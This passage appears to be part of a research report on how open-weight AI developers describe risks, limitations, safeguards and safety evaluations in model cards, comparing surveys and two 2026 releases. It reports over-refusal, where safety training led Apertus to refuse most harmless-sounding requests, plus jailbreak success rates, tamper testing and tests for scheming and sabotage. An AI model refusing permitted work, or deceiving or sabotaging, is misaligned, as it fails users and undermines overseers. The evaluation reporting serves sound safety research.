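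The search can also miss real warnings. The list has no entry for "risk", "safety", "limitation", "misuse" or "toxic". It includes "harm", but without the asterisk that marks a word as matching longer forms, so a search that followed this notation would have missed the disclaimer "may generate harmful content". The search would also count an untouched Hugging Face template as a safety statement, because the template's heading "Bias, Risks, and Limitations" contains the word "bias". Few models in the top 500 are likely to have a blank template, but across the whole site the search would count tens of thousands of empty sections as safety statements.

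Liang and colleagues and Rao and colleagues searched for section headings, which avoids the problem with "capabilities" because a heading is at least meant to introduce the subject. But a heading search doesn't show whether the section has any content. When Rao and colleagues also checked the contents, the share fell from 13.9% to 2.1%.

Other surveys have produced figures in the same wide range. In addition to their main study, Mamirov and colleagues graded 100 Hugging Face cards and found that about 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially. Those cards were evidently much better documented than most, since more than 90% reported evaluation metrics, while Chakraborti and colleagues found any evaluation for only 15.9% of usable models. At the lower end, *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 Hugging Face models in which 18% reported information about bias.

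Among searches for risk sections, the best figure for popular models is still from Liang and colleagues, who found one in 39% of the top 100. That figure dates from October 2022, before ChatGPT. The share may be higher now, since large companies publish more of the most popular models than they did then. Checking would mean reading the 500 cards, which would take about a working week at five minutes each.

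## Which risk statements are concrete and which are generic?

When developers write about risk, they mostly name a hazard without saying when it occurs or how often. Test results are more concrete, but most developers don't report any on a given social risk. Statements about limitations and safeguards probably fall in between. This order is tentative because none of the surveys graded all four kinds of statement on one scale, and several recorded only whether a topic came up.

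### What developers write in the risk section

Rao and colleagues built their catalogue of 2,863 risks by giving GPT-4o definitions of risk and having it split each filled-in risk section into short entries such as "Underperforms on non-English languages". GPT-4o then sorted every entry three times into one of seven categories, and the team kept a category only if GPT-4o chose it at least twice. On 50 entries that people also sorted, GPT-4o's categories matched theirs 84% of the time. The team later reviewed the whole catalogue and judged fewer than 1% of entries misclassified. That error rate is much lower than 84% agreement suggests, perhaps because the categories overlap and a reviewer can accept a reasonable label that they wouldn't have chosen.

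The prompt limited each catalogue entry to 20 words, which may have cut some conditions and numbers and made the entries look less precise. But when two entries were nearly the same, the team kept the longer or more informative one, so the catalogue tends to contain the most detailed version of each risk. A typical model card could well be vaguer.

The team also read the entries for common themes and found five. Developers repeat the same few concerns in different words. Many entries are ambiguous. The level of detail varies a lot. The concerns cover many uses of AI, from writing code to generating images. And many entries are warnings about deployment, for example against using a model in place of a lawyer.

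The ambiguous entries include generic statements such as "makes mistakes", "generates confusion" and "is not immune from issues that plague modern large language models". Other entries are much more specific, such as those about trouble with "texts longer than 128 tokens" (roughly a hundred English words), "jpeg artifacts", and an emotion classifier that does badly on the label "fear". An engineer can act on the first problem by splitting long texts. All three statements would be checkable if the developer also reported how much worse the model does and on what data.

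Most of the catalogue is about bias and technical failure. The 44% for discrimination and toxicity is made up of unfair discrimination or misrepresentation (24%), toxic content (12%) and unequal performance across groups (8%). Another 37% are failures and limitations of the system, nearly all of them a lack of capability or robustness. Misinformation accounts for 10%, and privacy and security for 3%. Overreliance on AI and socioeconomic or environmental harm are each below 2%. (The paper gives the same 44% and 37% for all 37,401 mentions, copies included, which would be quite a coincidence, so one pair of figures may be a slip.)

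The 4% for malicious use was four times the share in 2022. But the 2022 catalogue had only 474 risks, so that share was about five entries.

### How much detail developers give about hazards

In *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024) graded how much detail developers gave. They started with 2,347 documents from GitHub and from the 2,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in December 2023, used keywords to find those that discussed ethics, and kept one from each group of near-identical texts. That left 265 documents, including 186 Hugging Face model cards. About half of the 265 described risky behaviour by the model, such as biased output or invented facts.

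Of the documents that described such behaviour, 75.3% mentioned it only briefly, 18.5% gave an example, and 6.2%, probably about eight documents, reported a result from an evaluation. One of these eight is the card for a toxic-comment classifier, which has a table of the model's performance for different ethnic groups, genders and disabilities. Mitchell and colleagues asked for this kind of breakdown in 2018.

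A single example can be informative. The card for T0, a language model from the research collaboration BigScience, reports that the model answered "yes" when asked whether the earth is flat. The card for ALBERT, an older language model, includes code that readers can run to see how its predictions differ for men and women. Neither example shows how often the problem occurs, but both are more useful than the warning in the card for Google's Flan-T5 that the model is "potentially vulnerable to generating equivalently inappropriate content".

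These percentages probably make the average developer look more specific about risk than they are. The sample leaves out documents that don't discuss ethics, and it counts copied text only once, no matter how many developers used it. The grades are also less reliable than the decimal places suggest, because they come from side notes that Gao and colleagues kept while coding the documents for another purpose, and one person did most of the coding.

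### Are developers more precise about technical failures than about misuse?

Statements about technical failures are plausibly more concrete than statements about misuse, because developers see technical failures during ordinary testing, while misuse depends on what strangers later do with the model. The examples that Rao and colleagues give mostly fit this pattern. The most precise ones concern input length and file formats. Their example of an unhelpful entry on misuse is "outputs realistic faces", from the card of a text-to-video model, which could refer to fraud, political forgery or a feature the developer is promoting.

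But some of the examples don't fit. "Makes mistakes" is about technical failure, and it is very vague. One of the most precise entries in the catalogue, "biases toward anime female characters", is about bias. The catalogue contains about 1,000 risks related to capability or robustness and only about 115 related to malicious use, so anyone looking for precise examples is more likely to find technical ones. The team didn't count vague entries by category, which would have settled the question.

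Gao and colleagues found that 38.3% of the mentions of biased output didn't name any group or kind of bias, and 28.8% of the mentions of objectionable output were only general warnings. Developers were somewhat more precise about their training data. About one in seven documents that raised inappropriate content in the data didn't name the kind of content. But a card can name kinds of bias by listing "gender, profession, race and religion" without giving any information about the model.

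Gao and colleagues found that most documents gave no specifics about factual errors, which are technical failures. They don't report what share of the misuse statements were vague, but they describe the entries as short and often in bullet points. The most common subject was harmful or offensive content (63.4% of mentions), followed by disinformation and propaganda (18.3%).

Developers seem to be precise about limits that follow from the model's design, such as the longest text it can read, because they know these without running a test. They are often vague about technical failures they would have to measure, such as how often the model invents facts. The idea that developers are precise about technical failures and vague about misuse is therefore only partly right.

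### Limitations and disclaimers

Most limitations sections on popular models' cards contain a disclaimer. Liang and colleagues used software to group the sentences in filled-in limitations sections by topic. Of the 100 most-downloaded cards, 39 had such a section, and about 35 of those (89.2%) included a disclaimer, compared with 11.6% of the sections on all cards. Limitations of the training data appeared in 30.1% of all the sections and limitations of the model in 27.2%, with similar shares in the top 100.

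A section with a disclaimer may also contain specific statements, so the 89.2% doesn't measure how many sections are generic. Some disclaimers are more useful than others. "Not intended for production" could go on any model's card. "Should not be considered a clinical diagnostic tool" rules out a particular use that someone might try with a medical model, although it doesn't describe how the model would fail.

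The statements about models vary just as widely. Some developers gave a maximum input length, such as 1,024 tokens. Others wrote that their model was built on BERT, an early language model from Google, and so "may have the same biases". This tells readers where the problem might come from, but they have to check BERT's documents to learn what the biases are. Liang and colleagues counted these topics but did not grade how detailed the statements were. Their data are from October 2022, when most risk sections were copies, so one widely pasted paragraph could substantially change the figures for all cards.

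Developers also state limitations by listing uses that are out of scope. Gao and colleagues found such lists in 26.8% of the documents they studied. About half of the entries concerned critical tasks, such as decisions about employment or education. The card for a model that guesses personality from writing rules out using it to judge people in those areas, a restriction an employer could easily follow. The card for Falcon 180B, a large model from a research institute in Abu Dhabi, lists "production use without adequate assessment of risks and mitigation" as out of scope. This excludes very little, because users can decide for themselves that their assessment was adequate.

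Model cards state limitations fairly often. *AI Model Cards*, by Mehraj, Cao and colleagues, examined 90 popular cards from four hosting sites in April 2025 and found limitations in 38, risk factors in 34 and bias in 22. This study also counted only whether the information was there.

### Safeguards

Developers describe safeguards they applied themselves and safeguards they advise users to add. Gao and colleagues found measures taken during development in 17.0% of the documents they studied, mostly choosing and cleaning data. Only 4.9% covered what developers did after development, and in some of those the developer said it hadn't followed up on the risks. Advice to people building on the model was more common, appearing in 28.3% of documents.

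About a third of the documents with advice (34.7%, or 26 of 75) included something a reader could act on, and the rest offered only abstract advice. The card for StableBeluga, a model from Stability AI, tells developers to "perform safety testing and tuning tailored to their specific applications". This is sensible, but readers probably also want to know what to test for. The card for Salesforce's CTRL recommends screening the model's inputs and outputs, and describes a check that blocks certain inputs. Filters like these made up 22.2% of all the advice. A third of the advice was very general, such as encouraging users to learn about the risks or take appropriate measures.

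The 34.7% can't be compared directly with the 24.7% of documents that gave an example or a result for a hazard, because the two scales measure different things. Advice to filter a model's output counts as actionable even if the developer has never tried it on that model. Many such recommendations are useful but would be equally true of any other language model, so they are generic on the four-level scale.

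Suno documented a safeguard better when it released its audio model Bark with a classifier meant to recognise Bark's recordings. Suno describes the classifier's accuracy only as "high", but anyone can measure it by generating recordings and running the public classifier on them.

Developers often describe a problem without describing a remedy. Mehraj and colleagues found risk factors in 34 of 90 model cards, but only 4 of those 34 described measures against them. Of the 22 cards that described bias, 5 described measures against it. The team also counted 13 cards with "safety and/or security measures", many of which sound like mitigations, so the figure of 4 depends on how they separated the two categories. Seven of the 90 cards were for Google's Gemini models, whose weights aren't public.

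None of these studies recorded whether the developer had tested a safeguard after fine-tuning.

### Evaluations

Evaluations are the most concrete of the four kinds of statement, partly because reporting a test result usually means giving at least a score and the name of the test. A developer can warn of bias in one line without such detail.

Mamirov and colleagues examined 100 Hugging Face model cards. More than 90% had some information about the model's architecture, 65% about safety evaluation, and about 60% about bias and fairness. Developers often mentioned safety evaluation, bias and limitations but rarely described them in depth.

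It would be unwise to rely on the 65% figure. The paper says that the 100 cards cover diverse models, but not how the team chose them. It also doesn't say who or what graded the cards, or how often two graders agreed. The write-up isn't very careful either. It gives out-of-scope uses as an example of a topic that fewer than half the cards cover, then says that roughly 60% cover it.

The same team separately scored 50 models, some of them closed. The largest gaps were in three areas, each worth 200 points (up to four per model). The models lost 148 points on tests for deceptive behaviour, 124 on hallucinations (invented facts) and 116 on child safety.

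In the most thorough study of evaluations, Reuel and colleagues collected release reports for 186 models, 131 of them open, between July and October 2025. They treated everything a developer published at launch, including any technical report, as one report. They also collected 248 later sources, such as research papers and leaderboards. Of these, 211 contained only third-party evaluations (tests by someone other than the model's developer), 17 contained only first-party evaluations (developers' tests of their own models), and 20 contained both.

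The study scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven kinds of social impact, with 0 for no mention and 1 for a vague one. The rules for environmental and financial costs were more lenient, because naming the hardware was enough for a 1. The study left out tests of dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, so a developer with excellent tests in that area could still score badly.

The table covers the 186 release reports. The averages follow from the quarterly scores in the paper.

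| Kind of social impact | Reports scoring 0 | Average, all reports | Average, reports scoring above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 50.0% | 0.91 | 1.8 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65.1% | 0.72 | 2.0 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67.2% | 0.70 | 2.1 |
| Environmental costs | 58.6% | 0.66 | 1.6 |
| Financial costs | 53.8% | 0.54 | 1.2 |
| Privacy | 82.8% | 0.28 | 1.6 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 91.9% | 0.12 | 1.5 |

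The overall average is low (0.56) mainly because most developers report nothing on these subjects, rather than because they write vaguely. Two-thirds of the reports scored 0 on bias, but the rest averaged 2.1, slightly above the score for a concrete result without much method. Some of these will be 1s and 3s that average out. More developers covered sensitive content, such as hate speech, but they gave a little less detail.

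### Whether reporting has improved, and who reports best

Release reports have become less detailed. The average score was 0.84 for the 17 models released in 2022, 0.58 for 2023, 0.55 for 2024 and 0.42 for the first nine months of 2025. The score for environmental costs fell the most, from 1.71 in 2022 to 0.23 in 2025, while the score for bias fell from 0.94 to 0.57. The overall average rose to 0.66 in the third quarter of 2025, but that quarter included only 11 models.

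New developers who had never reported much could account for some of the decline, but not all of it, because Reuel and colleagues also found declines at individual companies, including Google and Anthropic. Meta reported detailed bias evaluations for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for the latest release in the study.

Third-party evaluations scored much higher than first-party ones, at 2.64 against 0.77. (The 0.77 seems to include tests that developers published after launch, since release reports alone average 0.56.) This comparison is rather unfair to developers because the team found third-party sources by searching for evaluations of each subject. A researcher who hadn't tested a model for bias therefore could not score 0 on bias, whereas a developer who hadn't tested for it usually did. Leaving out the zeros raises the average for release reports to 1.7. Outsiders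 still gave more detail, but about half of the apparent gap comes from developers who reported nothing.

Third parties also concentrate on what they can test. Of their 2,719 scores, each for one model on one subject, 1,388 were for sensitive content and none were for the working conditions of labellers and moderators.

Open models did better than closed ones mainly on costs. After adjusting for factors such as the year and the developer, Reuel and colleagues found that the odds of a higher score on financial costs were about twice as high for open models (95% interval 1.2 to 3.3 times). The estimate for environmental costs was similar but less certain. Since naming the hardware earns a point on both subjects, this may only mean that developers of open models publish more engineering details. Open and closed models showed no clear difference on bias, privacy or unequal performance. Open models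 scored slightly lower on sensitive content, though that could be chance. The analysis pooled developers' reports with outsiders' tests, so it doesn't show whether developers who release their weights are themselves more specific about harm.

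## What do the leading open-weight developers report?

Casper and colleagues read the release documents of ten heavily downloaded open-weight developers and found that only OpenAI reported testing its model under tampering. They ranked organisations by total Hugging Face downloads as of 15 October 2025, kept the top ten that had released a general-purpose text model that year, and took the most popular model from each. They searched the technical reports and model cards for five kinds of safeguard that matter particularly when the weights are public: choosing training data for safety, training the model to resist tampering, testing it under tampering, releasing it in stages, and using provenance methods, which help identify a model and its origin.

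None of the ten developers mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or provenance methods. They differed on the other two:

| Model | Developer | Training data chosen for safety | Tests under tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 | IBM | dedicated section | no mention |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | paragraph | dedicated paper |
| Nemotron-Nano | Nvidia | paragraph | no mention |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | paragraph | no mention |
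| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 1–3 sentences | no mention |
| Gemma 3 | Google | 1–3 sentences | no mention |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | no mention | no mention |
| EXAONE-Deep | LG AI Research | no mention | no mention |
| LLaDA-8B | GSAI-ML | no mention | no mention |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.AI | no mention | no mention |

Casper and colleagues warn that "no mention" doesn't mean "not done". They suggest that developers who don't mention these safeguards may not use them, may use them without reporting it, or may be waiting for methods that work. Most developers who don't mention tamper-resistant training are probably waiting for a method that works, since outsiders have broken even the best published defences fairly quickly. DeepSeek and LG, however, could well have filtered their training data without thinking it worth mentioning, since many developers block websites full of adult or toxic material.

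The table also leaves out some safety work. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have published separate filter models that can screen a language model's inputs and outputs, but the study excluded these because they aren't specific to open-weight models.

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested what the model could do if malicious users tampered with it. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. The paper on the tests also reports that data filtering, a safeguard OpenAI tried on gpt-oss, failed, which is a specific disclosure whatever its length.

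Casper and colleagues also examined six image and video models that other researchers had identified as common tools for making deepfakes. The developers of two of them, FLUX and Wan2.x, wrote one to three sentences about choosing training data for safety. The documents for the other four (Stable Diffusion 1.x, Stable Video Diffusion, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video) mentioned none of the five safeguards. This is a poor record, because the misuse of such models is well documented. People who make synthetic child sexual abuse material mostly use modified open-weight image models. Stability AI's paper on Stable Diffusion dates from 2021, though, when there had been much less of this misuse.

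### Scores on the Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies' flagship models, five of them open-weight, on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what the companies disclose. Five indicators cover risks: whether the company lists the risks it considered, reports risk tests at release, publishes the code and prompts needed to repeat those tests, names outsiders who tested the model before release, and names those it hired to test for risks. Another five cover mitigations (safeguards).

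| Developer and model | Risk indicators met | Mitigation indicators met | Fullest disclosure about risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | test results with code and prompts |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | test results |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | list of risks |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | list of risks |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | nothing that met the standard |

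The last column roughly matches the four-level scale. A list of risks may well be generic, results for a particular model are specific, and results published with the code and prompts are close to checkable. Of the 13 companies, open or closed, only IBM published a risk test that outsiders could repeat. A developer with a zero may still have written a little about safety, as Alibaba did about Qwen3's training data.

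Disclosure about safeguards was weaker. IBM was the only one of the five open-weight developers to report how well its safeguards worked, and none of the 13 companies gave outsiders the means to repeat such a test. The mitigation scores for IBM and AI21 Labs are also slightly inflated, because each company must have earned one of its points for describing how it protects its model's weights from theft, even though it releases those weights publicly.

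Stanford CRFM's website *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) shows that open-weight developers outscored closed ones overall and in each of the index's three broad areas. Their lead is less clear on the ten indicators for risks and mitigations. On average, they met 40% of the risk indicators, against 28% for closed developers, but only 32% of the mitigation indicators, against 40%. Without IBM, the open-weight averages would be 25% for risks and 20% for mitigations.

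These scores also don't describe what a downloader sees, because a company can earn a point for something it wrote for the index and never put in a model card. IBM, AI21 Labs and Meta reported on themselves, indicator by indicator, while Wan and colleagues searched for information about Alibaba and DeepSeek, which submitted nothing. Every company could then respond to its draft score, and the responses raised scores by about ten points on average and AI21's by 19. Alibaba and DeepSeek might have scored higher if they had taken part, though Meta took part and met only one of the ten indicators.

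Meta's overall score fell by about half between 2024 and 2025, a drop of 29 points. Among the six companies that the index has covered every year, Meta ranked first in 2023 and now ranks last. The decline probably reflects a real change in Meta's reporting, not just changes to the index. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same and several became stricter, but Amazon, Anthropic and Google faced the same changes and lost only 2 to 6 points. Reuel and colleagues also found that Meta's reporting on bias had become vaguer.

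The index doesn't cover Nvidia, Microsoft or Zhipu (now called Z.AI), although all three are among the ten most-downloaded developers in the study by Casper and colleagues. Nvidia and Microsoft declined to take part, and Zhipu didn't respond. The index scores OpenAI and Google only on closed models, not on gpt-oss or Gemma. It also excludes universities and non-profit groups.

### Two releases from July 2026

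Thinking Machines released Inkling on 15 July 2026. Nine days later, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus 1.5 in two sizes (8B and 70B). Both developers tested versions of their models without safeguards. Neither was in the 2025 study, where nine of the ten developers had not reported doing so. Inkling and Apertus show how specific a recent release can be, but it would be a mistake to treat them as typical.

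Below is one statement of each kind from Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) and from the Apertus technical report, *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026). Each statement is shown with its grade on the four-level scale.

| | Inkling (model card) | Grade | Apertus 1.5 (technical report) | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | "occasional tendency to comply with role-play and indirectly framed prompts" | generic | "remains vulnerable to human-written jailbreaks (31.5%)" | checkable |
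| Limitation | "degraded performance in long multi-turn conversations" | generic | "Short-form hallucination on questions about real entities does not improve" | checkable |
| Test | 78.0% on FORTRESS Adversarial | specific | "resists direct harmful requests (1.3% attack success)" | checkable |
| Safeguard | "We applied mitigations to reduce risks before release" | generic | "only about 16,000 refusal-style safety samples out of 3.7 million" | checkable |

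The comparison is a little unfair to Thinking Machines, because a technical report has much more room than a model card. But the Apertus report is dated October, about three months after the release, and at least one of its safety results seems to be missing from the card. Xu and colleagues say their table of image tests includes the 33 in the model card plus one more, which measures how often harmful requests succeed when they come with a picture. They succeeded 38.0% of the time with the 8B model and 28.5% with the 70B.

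### Hazards and limitations

In its hazard statement for Inkling, Thinking Machines warns that the model may give harmful answers when prompts use role-play or indirect wording. This is more useful than "may generate harmful content", since an engineer would know to try some role-play prompts. But the company adds that this behaviour is "consistent with what you would see from any open-weight model", which makes the statement largely generic. The company could easily have made it specific by citing the score for adversarial prompts in its own table, since open-weight models differ widely on that score.

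The limitations Thinking Machines lists for Inkling are, in its words, "general limitations common to foundation models". They include invented facts, missed instructions, biases from the training data and uneven performance across languages. The company warns that Inkling may not know about events after its training cutoff, but doesn't give the date. Like other developers, it gives exact figures for limits that follow from the design, such as 20 minutes of audio. The model card has a more useful figure on factual errors among the general test results, two sections before the one on risks and limitations. Inkling scored 43.9% on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, against 77.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

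Xu and colleagues report factual errors in enough detail for a reader to plan for them. When they asked the 8B model short questions about real people, places and things, it answered 15.2% correctly, declined 13.3% and made something up for 71.5%. The 70B model made something up for 59.6%, up from 54.0% for the previous version. But when asked about things that don't exist, the 8B model declined to answer 87.1% of the time, up from 27.0%. A company using the model therefore knows that checking its answers about real subjects is much more important than guarding against questions about things that don't exist. Xu and colleagues name the model that judged the answers, explain that it differs from the one the test's inventors used, and report that using a third judge changed the rates by at most two points.

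The Apertus developers are also more precise than Thinking Machines about long conversations. Users had reported that Apertus 1.0 broke down in long conversations, particularly when the language switched. Manual tests of version 1.5 found a new fault, in which the model names the wrong developer as its own in some languages.

### Test results

For Inkling, Thinking Machines gives three safety scores, each next to the scores of eight other models. On adversarial prompts from FORTRESS, a public safety test, Inkling scored 78.0%. The other open-weight models ranged from 36.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 77.6% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, and the highest closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 96.0%. A person choosing between models needs this comparison. Elsewhere, the company wrote that Inkling was in line with other open-weight models on its internal tests, which conveys little when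 those models' scores can vary as widely as they do on FORTRESS. The scores on StrongREJECT, another public test of harmful requests, are much less informative because all nine models scored between 98.0% and 99.8%.

These results are specific but not checkable. Thinking Machines doesn't explain what the percentages measure. They are presumably the share of harmful prompts that the model handled safely and the share of harmless prompts that it answered. If so, Claude Fable 5, with 96.0% on harmful prompts and 55.1% on harmless ones, would be a cautious model that often refuses harmless requests. Inkling scored 95.9% on the harmless prompts. The card doesn't include the number of prompts, the judge, the system prompt or any margin of error, and it isn't clear who tested the rival models. An outsider who downloaded Inkling and got 70% on the harmful prompts wouldn't know whether the company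 had made a mistake or had used a different judge.

Xu and colleagues tested Apertus on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and published their evaluation code. The 8B model complied with 1.3% of direct requests and with 31.5% of requests that people had reworded to get around refusals. They give the overall rate as 26.5%, which implies about five reworded requests for every direct one:

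(1.3 + 5 × 31.5) / 6 ≈ 26.5

With equal numbers of each kind of request, the compliance rate would have been about 16%, and a developer that tested only direct requests could have reported 1.3%. Readers can work this out because Xu and colleagues report results for both kinds. They also report that Alibaba's Qwen3.5, at a similar size, did better, complying with 1.6% of the same mix of requests. They give no margins of error, so the results fall slightly short of a complete statement, but outsiders have what they need to repeat the test.

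The detail also lets readers check the developers' summary. Xu and colleagues write that safety training moved the results in the intended direction compared with Apertus 1.0, and that toxicity in the model's continuations of text was low throughout. But in their table, toxicity on a multilingual test rose from 4.7% to 7.9% for the 8B model and from 3.7% to 7.0% for the 70B. These rates may still be low, since Llama 3.3 got 6.3%, but the increases are not in the intended direction. The largest improvement, on a test called ToxiGen, is weaker evidence than it looks because the team used that test to guide the training. They also disclose this, and they did not use HarmBench this way.

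Safety training also made Apertus refuse many more harmless requests. On a difficult set of requests that sound harmful but mostly aren't, the 8B model refused 3.6% after its first round of fine-tuning and 81.5% by the end. The 70B model's refusal rate rose from 2.9% to 67.6%. Some of those requests deserve a refusal, so Xu and colleagues advise readers to look at the trend rather than the exact rate. Anyone planning a customer service tool would want to know about this increase, but a developer that reported only HarmBench could have left it out.

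### Safeguards

The sentence "We applied mitigations to reduce risks before release" is general enough to appear on any model card. Thinking Machines is no more specific about training data, saying that its processing "may include" filtering to remove low-quality data "or to advance safety or other objectives". Readers can't tell from this whether the company removed any data for safety reasons, or what it removed. Its most practical advice is the sensible precaution of putting a filter such as Llama Guard around the model, but the company reports no test of how much this helps.

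Although the Apertus figure of 16,000 safety examples concerns training, anyone can check it by counting the examples in the fine-tuning data, which Xu and colleagues have published. They have also published copies of the model from successive stages of training, so an outsider can run the same test on the copies from before and after a stage of safety training to see what difference it made. None of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index had made that kind of check possible.

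Xu and colleagues acknowledge the limits of these safeguards, writing that the main defence against misuse of Apertus is "capability limitations, rather than alignment", meaning that the model isn't good enough to be of much help to a criminal. One of their own results casts some doubt on this. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, the 8B model got 53.5% right and Qwen3.5 got 45.8%, although Qwen3.5 also refuses far more. Multiple-choice answers are a poor guide to whether a model could help anyone carry out an attack, and Xu and colleagues treat this test as a rough proxy, relying more on manual tests. But the claim that the model isn't capable enough still needs evidence, and it will need new evidence with each better version.

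The Hugging Face page for the smaller model, Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, also requires users to accept an acceptable use policy and share their email address and username before downloading the files. Xu and colleagues explain that this records users' agreement and lets the team send them updates.

Thinking Machines came close to a staged release with its smaller model, Inkling-Small. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company previewed the model on the day it released Inkling but held back the weights until it had done more testing. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) gives the release date as 30 July, about two weeks after the preview.

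Axios also reports that the last phase of Inkling's training used data generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model card describes this data only as "synthetically generated". The omission matters a little for risk, because a model can pick up faults from the model that produced its training data, and Kimi K2.5 scored 54.1% on the adversarial prompts. Inkling's much higher score suggests that it didn't inherit that weakness, but a reader who knew the source could check for Kimi K2.5's other weaknesses too.

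### What both developers keep back

Readers learn much less about the tests that both developers ran with the safeguards removed than about the benchmarks.

Thinking Machines tested Inkling for dangerous knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks and concluded that it adds no material risk to that from existing open-weight models, but gives no figures from these tests. The company also tested for deception and sabotage and found the model "materially below frontier capabilities". Both findings compare Inkling with other models, but the card doesn't name those models or give the size of the gap. The standard in the first finding also becomes easier to meet each time another developer releases a stronger open model.

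Inkling's model card refers to outside testers but doesn't name them. Thinking Machines named them in its blog post of 31 July, sixteen days after the release. Scale AI looked at general misuse, Handshake AI at conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI at weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research at scheming and sabotage. The post also describes an internal test in 17 languages that pairs harmful prompts with similar but harmless ones in text, images and audio. These details are among the most specific the company has written about Inkling's safety, and they would have added only a few lines to the card.

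Xu and colleagues describe manually reviewing every version of Apertus that they considered releasing, for risks including weapons, child sexual abuse, cyberattacks, disinformation, harmful health advice and defamation. A single risk that was both likely and severe would have stopped the release. They also gave independent outsiders early access, including to versions without safeguards. They don't publish the criteria for the manual tests, because these could help people with bad intentions, but they offer the review report on request. That is a reasonable compromise for weapons, but it's harder to see why publishing the criteria for defamation or bad health advice would be dangerous. Those are among the harms that an ordinary business using Apertus is most likely to cause.

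### Chinese developers' models in a competitor's card

The Inkling card also gives scores on the adversarial prompts for four recent Chinese models: 71.3% for Z.AI's GLM 5.2, 65.6% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, 54.1% for Kimi K2.5 and 36.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Thinking Machines chose these tests, and the missing details about the judge and settings matter even more when the results are unfavourable to its competitors. But all four models have open weights, so anyone with enough hardware, including their developers, could run FORTRESS on them and publish different scores.

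Z.AI, whose GLM-4.5 had "no mention" in every column of the 2025 study, has since written about risk. In November 2026 it published a guide with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, called *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The guide explains that harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, and that a flaw in a popular base model spreads to everything people build on it. It also argues that developers who plan to publish a model's weights should start pre-release safety checks at lower levels of capability. The guide goes well beyond what most developers have written, but it describes the hazards of open-weight models in general. The Inkling card is a better source on how often GLM 5.2 complies with harmful requests.

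## Why are so many risk statements blank, copied or generic?

Blank, copied and generic risk statements probably have different causes. Most blank statements are in model cards that software generated and the uploader never edited. Developers copy statements when they reuse someone else's model or want a standard disclaimer. Those who try to write something specific often lack the tests, training or encouragement to do so. The evidence is strongest for blank statements, because researchers can see the unedited template in the files. For copied and generic statements, the evidence comes mainly from interviews with 27 people about their own field.

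### Blank sections and lost warnings

Hugging Face's template includes the heading "Bias, Risks, and Limitations", so an uploader who writes nothing still publishes a risk section, but one that describes no risks. Most of the risk sections that Rao and colleagues found had been left unfilled in this way.

Training tools can fill in some sections of a model card automatically, though. Liang and colleagues found 639 cards with a section on environmental impact in 2022, and training tools had apparently written 542 of them (85%). These tools track carbon emissions during training, so they can report a figure, but training produces no safety result for them to put in the risk section.

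Derivative models keep their parents' technical settings much better than their warnings. According to *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026), a derivative keeps on average 98.2% of its parent's configuration keys (the named settings in a model's files) and 88.4% of its tags. Software may need those settings to run the model, but it doesn't need the warnings. Laufer and colleagues found that the parent's card is about twice as long as the derivative's, a difference of around 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivatives have cards that contain the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". The phrase appears only in the cards of fine-tuned models and adapters (small add-ons that change a model's behaviour), which suggests that it comes from the software people use to make them.

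A reader can go back to the original model's card only if the derivative's card names that model. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) examined more than 800,000 Hugging Face models and found that about 60% had no card or one with no useful information about the model they came from. Some of these may not have been derived from another model. Even the informative cards often named only the first model in the family, and a manual check of 500 cards suggested that fewer than half named the model from which theirs was directly derived.

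Derivative models can also lose the original model's list of forbidden uses. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent models and their derivatives, and found that the licence changed in 15% of them. Google's Gemma licence forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. But when derivatives of Gemma models changed licence, they most often moved to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which lists forbidden uses.

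### Developers who don't know what to write

For *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 developers in the US and EU who had documented generative AI models on Hugging Face or GitHub. The developers were unsure what to write, how to test and describe it, and whose job the documentation was.

Some developers doubted that anyone wanted to read about risks. A developer of models for creative writing said his users skip the documentation and ask for advice on Discord, a chat service. An academic developer wrote at length about ethical considerations but never received feedback on the section about bias and limitations.

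Developers also preferred to report what was easy to measure. One used FairFace, a public benchmark, to test an image-and-text model for bias because the benchmark was easy to run and other people had used it. He didn't report how often the model invented facts, partly because he rarely saw companies use such tests. A gap like this can last a long time if every developer waits for others to use a test first.

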